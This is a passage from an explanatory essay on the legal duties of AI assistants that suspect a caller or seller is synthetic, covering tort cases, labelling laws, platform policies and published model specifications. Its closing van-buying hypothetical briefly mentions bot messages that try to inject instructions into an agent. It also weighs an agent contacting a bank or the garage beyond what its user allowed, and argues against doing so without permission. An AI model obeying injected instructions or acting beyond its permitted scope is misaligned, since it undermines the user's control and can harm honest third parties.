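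*Tarasoff* does not closely fit an assistant that fails to warn its user about a fraudulent caller. The therapist's duty arose from his relationship with his patient, who was the dangerous person, but an assistant listening to a call has no relationship with the fraudster. The case would fit better if a fraudster used an assistant to plan a deepfake call to a named pensioner. The company behind the assistant would then have a relationship with the dangerous person, and the pensioner would be an identifiable person outside that relationship. Even so, *Tarasoff* concerned a killing, and California later passed a statute limiting the therapist's duty to serious threats of physical violence. A court would have to extend the duty a long way to cover theft.

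A user could instead argue that she has a special relationship with the assistant itself, as a passenger has with a railway, because she relies on it and it may have evidence she can't hear. This argument is reasonable for an assistant she pays to screen her calls, but much weaker for one that only takes notes in her meetings.

The *Tarasoff* court also accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, and thought that saving lives justified them. This argument is weaker when the danger is financial and when, as in the earlier example, 98% of the warnings would be wrong.

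### Offering protection and then failing to provide it

Someone who has no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground with its barge after a lighthouse lamp failed. The Coast Guard hadn't been obliged to run a lighthouse there, but the US Supreme Court held that once the Coast Guard had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

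A call assistant that advertises deepfake alerts is in a similar position. A user who has turned the alerts on may stay on a call she would otherwise have ended. Missing one convincing voice clone wouldn't necessarily make the company negligent, just as the Coast Guard never guaranteed that no ship would run aground. The user would have a better case if an update had disabled the detector and nobody told her, or if the detector had flagged the voice and the company had chosen to suppress the alert.

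The *Restatement* limits this rule to physical harm, however, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in negligence cases. A user who lost her savings might have a stronger claim under contract or consumer protection law, especially if the company had promised more than it delivered.

A specific promise can also help an outsider. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She said a Yahoo executive had promised to have them removed, but nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that Section 230, the American law that generally protects online services from liability for what others post, blocked her negligence claim, but it let her pursue a claim based on the promise. Matthew Herrick had no such promise when his former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating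 app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Another appeals court rejected his claims in 2019, including the claim that Grindr's design was defective.

### Negligent design

Section 230 gives less protection when the complaint is about a company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that showed a user's speed. They said it had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. An appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned the filter and not anyone's message.

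Courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to AI. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed his mother's negligence and product liability claims to go ahead, treating the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the design was defective. The case also concerned what a chatbot said to its own user, so it would apply only by analogy to a chatbot that failed to mention someone else's deepfake.

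American judges often use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a design was careless. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it would have been less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is close to the earlier rule for deciding when a warning is worth giving. In that rule's example, a flagged call justified advice to call back but not a pop-up saying that the voice was synthetic. A designer would look careless for leaving out the advice, but could reasonably leave out the pop-up. A court would not have figures as neat as those invented ones, but a company whose records showed the flag would find it harder to defend saying nothing than choosing mild wording.

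A company may take on more legal risk by falsely reassuring a user than by saying nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant carelessly told a user "this is a real person" might be liable for the payment she then made, since a claim for negligent misrepresentation can cover purely financial loss.

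### Wrongly calling a person a bot

An honest caller whom an assistant wrongly flags as synthetic has mostly different legal arguments from the user's, because the company never offered to protect him and he didn't rely on its detector. His most natural claim would be defamation, which requires a false statement to someone else, here the user, that damages his reputation. Calling him an impostor would probably damage his reputation, though saying only that he sounds synthetic may not damage it much.

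In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the statement and ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors. A company whose assistant interrupts a call with an alert could point to similar warnings, but arguing that users weren't meant to believe the alert would be awkward.

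The wording of a warning could decide a lawsuit over it. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a security program had flagged a competitor's software. A federal appeals court held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims the competitor could challenge, while "potentially unwanted program" was too subjective. The case is only an analogy because it concerned false advertising between competitors, but it suggests that "this voice may be synthetic" is legally safer than "this is a fake". Unfortunately, the safer wording gives the user no way to find out whether the voice is synthetic.

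Discrimination law may give some callers a stronger claim. US disability rules require businesses open to the public to answer calls made through a telephone relay service as they answer any others. The reasoning behind that requirement also applies to the man with motor neurone disease who calls the dentist through his own speech device, though he isn't using a relay service. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge allowed a job applicant to argue that a company selling AI screening tools could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers using them. A company selling a detector that rejected interviewees with certain accents could face a similar claim.

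Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, tests on general text found it was 53% accurate. The case protects both the users who rely on detectors and the people accused because of their results.

### Laws that make intermediaries label or warn

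Several governments have stopped relying on the common law and now regulate how intermediaries handle other people's content. China's labelling measures come closest to requiring platforms to guess. A platform must label a file as synthetic if the file's hidden data shows that AI made it, and as "possibly" synthetic if only the uploader says so. If the platform has neither kind of evidence but detects traces of AI generation, it must treat the content as "suspected" synthetic and say so beside it.

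India's rules require large social media services to ask users whether the audio or video they are posting is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label whatever turns out to be synthetic. The rules don't cover plain text, and they exclude some good-faith uses of AI for accessibility or translation. California's amended AI Transparency Act requires less of platforms. They must look for standard provenance data, which records where a file came from, and show it to users, but they don't have to judge whether content without it is synthetic.

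Australia's Scams Prevention Framework applies whether or not a scam involves AI. It covers banks, telephone companies and certain digital platforms, including direct messaging services, once the responsible minister designates their sector. A business with reasonable grounds to suspect a scam must take reasonable steps to disrupt it. If its response is proportionate, the business has some protection from lawsuits for blocking something for up to 28 days while it investigates. This makes it easier to act quickly, but the harm from a mistaken block falls on the honest person who was blocked.

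A Vermont law applies to dating services. If a service bans a member because it thinks he may be using a false identity or trying to defraud people, it must tell the Vermont members who replied to his messages, usually within 24 hours. The notice must name the account, explain the ban and advise recipients never to send money. The law also protects services from private lawsuits over these notices.

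| Law | Trigger | Required act | Date | Private conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Hidden data, a user's declaration or detected traces of AI | A label of synthetic, possibly synthetic or suspected synthetic | In force since 1 September 2025 | Apparently not; the labels are for published content |
| India's amended IT rules | A user posts synthetic audio or video to a large social media service | Ask for a declaration, check it and label the content | In force since 20 February 2026 | Probably not; the duty concerns content that users display, upload or publish |
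| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended | A file on a large platform carries provenance data | Detect the data and let users inspect it | Platform duties start on 1 January 2027 | Not telephone calls; files on "mass messaging" platforms may be covered |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Reasonable grounds to suspect a scam | Reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | Law since February 2025; duties start when the minister designates a sector | Yes, on designated messaging and telephone services |
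| Vermont's online dating law | The service bans a member for suspected fraud | Notify the members who replied | Already in force | Yes |

The entries for China and India on private conversations are inferences from the wording of the rules, but the pattern in the table is still fairly clear. The laws about AI mostly cover published content, while the laws that cover private conversations are about fraud. Neither these laws nor the ones on self-disclosure require an assistant to tell its user that a caller is probably synthetic. The Vermont law comes closest to requiring a third-party warning in a private conversation. If the woman lived in Vermont and the dating site banned the engineer for suspected fraud, she would hear about it whether or not a machine had written his messages. But she would hear only after the site had decided to ban him, which could be after she had paid.

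### Messaging, dating and meeting services

Companies also have their own policies on scams and fake accounts, and messaging services mostly warn about risky situations. In October 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp would warn people who try to share their screen with an unknown contact during a video call. On Messenger, it was testing a warning for suspicious messages from new contacts that also offers to send recent messages to Meta's AI for review. Users who accept don't have to copy the chat into an assistant themselves, but the messages they send are no longer end-to-end encrypted. Neither warning requires the software to decide whether the contact is a bot.

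Dating services care more about whether a profile belongs to a real person, because they offer introductions to real people. In many places, Tinder asks new users for a short video selfie, which its Face Check feature compares with their profile photos. Bumble uses AI to find and remove fake profiles, and since 2024 its users have been able to report someone for using AI-generated photos or videos. Such checks make it harder to build a profile from a stranger's pictures, but they don't reveal who writes the messages, and a romance fraudster who uses his own face would pass.

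A dating service may also have a financial reason not to share its suspicions. In a 2019 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission accused Match.com of holding back messages that came from accounts it suspected of fraud when the recipient was a paying subscriber, while using similar messages to persuade other people to subscribe. A judge dismissed those claims in 2022 under Section 230, so no court decided whether they were true. Match later paid $14 million to settle the rest of the case. If the claims were true, Match told people that someone was interested in them without sharing a suspicion that would have protected them.

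Meeting services leave more of the decision to the organiser. Microsoft announced in early 2026 that Teams would warn people about outside callers who seem to be impersonating a known brand. It also said Teams would label outside bots waiting to join a meeting, so that the organiser could decide whether to admit them. Most of these bots are note-takers that somebody invited. An organisation can add a detector such as OmniSpeech's to Zoom. An employer that installs one chooses for everyone in the meeting, including guests who never agreed to it.

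### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. That version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with an earlier version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

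The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier doesn't seem to address an assistant that suspects someone else of being synthetic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the main changes in the new version as concerning context, oversight and agency. Applying either version to this case therefore requires inference.

The rule on honesty favours telling the user. In the 2025 version, lying by omission includes "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A well-founded suspicion that a new friend is a program is surely such information. The assistant should also say how confident it is, so a weak hunch wouldn't justify a flat statement. By default, the rule protects third parties as well as users, which is another reason not to call someone fake on weak evidence.

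But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes honesty as a default that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells its bot to hide which model it runs on, and OpenAI counts the bot's evasive answer as correct. A dating service that built its assistant on an OpenAI model could perhaps tell it never to comment on whether other members are real. Using a model to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies, but those are separate from the Spec.

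The Spec is more cautious about interrupting. It describes an assistant watching a user through a camera. The assistant should speak up if scaffolding above him looks about to collapse, but if he walks away from a lit stove, it should say nothing until the pan starts to smoke. OpenAI wrote this rule for injury and death, but it suggests a similar approach to fraud, in which the assistant would stay silent during the engineer's six weeks of friendly messages and speak up when he asks for $8,000. The comparison is imperfect because the user can see the stove, whereas the woman may not know that her friend could be a program.

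The new version supports warning the user and then respecting her decision. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, without treating its prediction of her choice as her actual choice. Under this principle, the assistant could warn the woman about the engineer and explain why, but it couldn't block her payment just because it predicts she will regret it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases. A caller who is 40% likely to be synthetic and has asked for nothing would be a hard case.

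The Spec also protects what the user has said in private. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new version in which a woman who has mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT must not reveal the pregnancy. An assistant that warned the man in the engineer's photographs would have to be just as careful about the woman's messages, even while trying to help him.

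### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft released a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, which should guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft is asking for feedback, so the final version may differ (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

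Revell reports that the draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That aim doesn't settle whether a Microsoft assistant should mention a suspected bot. By inference, human control favours giving the user the evidence and letting her decide, and counts against contacting her bank without asking her. It gives less guidance on how much a model should volunteer when she hasn't asked and nothing dangerous has happened.

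### An agent that finds it is negotiating with a bot

These rules matter most when the user isn't there. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to buy a used van for up to £14,000, including a deposit of £500. The seller says she is Carol, a garage owner in Leeds. She answers every message within two seconds, even at three in the morning, and never loses track of a detail. The agent concludes that Carol is probably a bot.

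A synthetic seller may be harmless. The garage could have a sales bot called Carol, and the user might not care as long as the van is good. But he would care if nobody at the garage knew about the sale, so the agent most needs to establish whether Carol can sell the van. It can call the garage's published number and ask whether the van is for sale. Such a call is an ordinary part of buying a vehicle, accuses nobody, and reveals almost nothing about the user.

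While it checks, the agent should treat Carol's messages with caution. A bot might ask for the buyer's maximum price "to continue", or include text that tries to give the agent new instructions. Under the 2025 Model Spec, instructions in such messages have no authority, and the agent should assess whether a recipient is trustworthy before sharing private information. The agent also should not lie to Carol just because she is probably a program. The lie would deceive the garage's owner, because the garage may have to honour what its bot agrees to.

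The agent should then report to the man before it commits his money. It could write: "The seller has offered the van for £12,800. I think I've been dealing with a bot, because it replied within two seconds at all hours. The garage hasn't confirmed that it has this van, so I haven't paid the deposit. Do you want me to wait until it opens?" The message separates what the agent observed from what it suspects and gives him a choice. If the garage had confirmed the sale, one line about the bot in the final summary would be enough.

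The law on human agents supports this. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the client facts that are material to the job or that the client would want to know. Software isn't legally an agent, so the rule applies only by analogy. The sentence in the European Commission's guidelines about AI agents that rely on another AI's output may support the same conclusion.

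Suppose the garage says it has no such van and its owner is called Martin. Someone is using the garage's name to collect deposits. The agent could tell Martin about the false listing, and perhaps report the seller's account to a bank, but the 2025 Model Spec seems to forbid both unless the user agrees. It requires an assistant to keep to the scope agreed with its user, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest, and not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. In another example, OpenAI treats an assistant as overstepping when it contacts the police for a user who is frightened by someone loitering outside his home. The new version also forbids models to get around restrictions by delegating, so the agent couldn't ask another agent to make the call.

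This strictness is reasonable because the agent may be wrong, and a bank that acted on its report could freeze an honest seller's account. A report would also reveal that the man is buying a van and perhaps how much he can spend. And a bank has good reason to suspect an unknown AI that calls about an urgent fraud.

Waiting for the user's permission mainly harms outsiders such as Martin and the fraudster's next victims, who would benefit from an immediate report and have no say in what the user permits. The agent can reduce this harm by asking, "May I tell the garage that someone is using its name?" Most people would probably agree. The agent could also ask at the start of the job, much as LG Uplus's customers register in advance which relatives the app may text. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before. This change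 should make such permissions easier for agents to act on.

The rule is hardest to defend if the agent has already paid the deposit and the man is asleep. His bank may be able to stop the payment, but only if it hears quickly. The agent should cancel the payment itself if its permissions allow that, and otherwise try to wake him. Calling the bank without permission might save him £500. But if agents could contact banks whenever they suspected fraud, a dishonest buyer could use a few bot-like messages to have an honest seller's payment stopped. A designer can avoid most of the dilemma by having the agent ask the man, before it spends anything, whether it may call his bank in an emergency.
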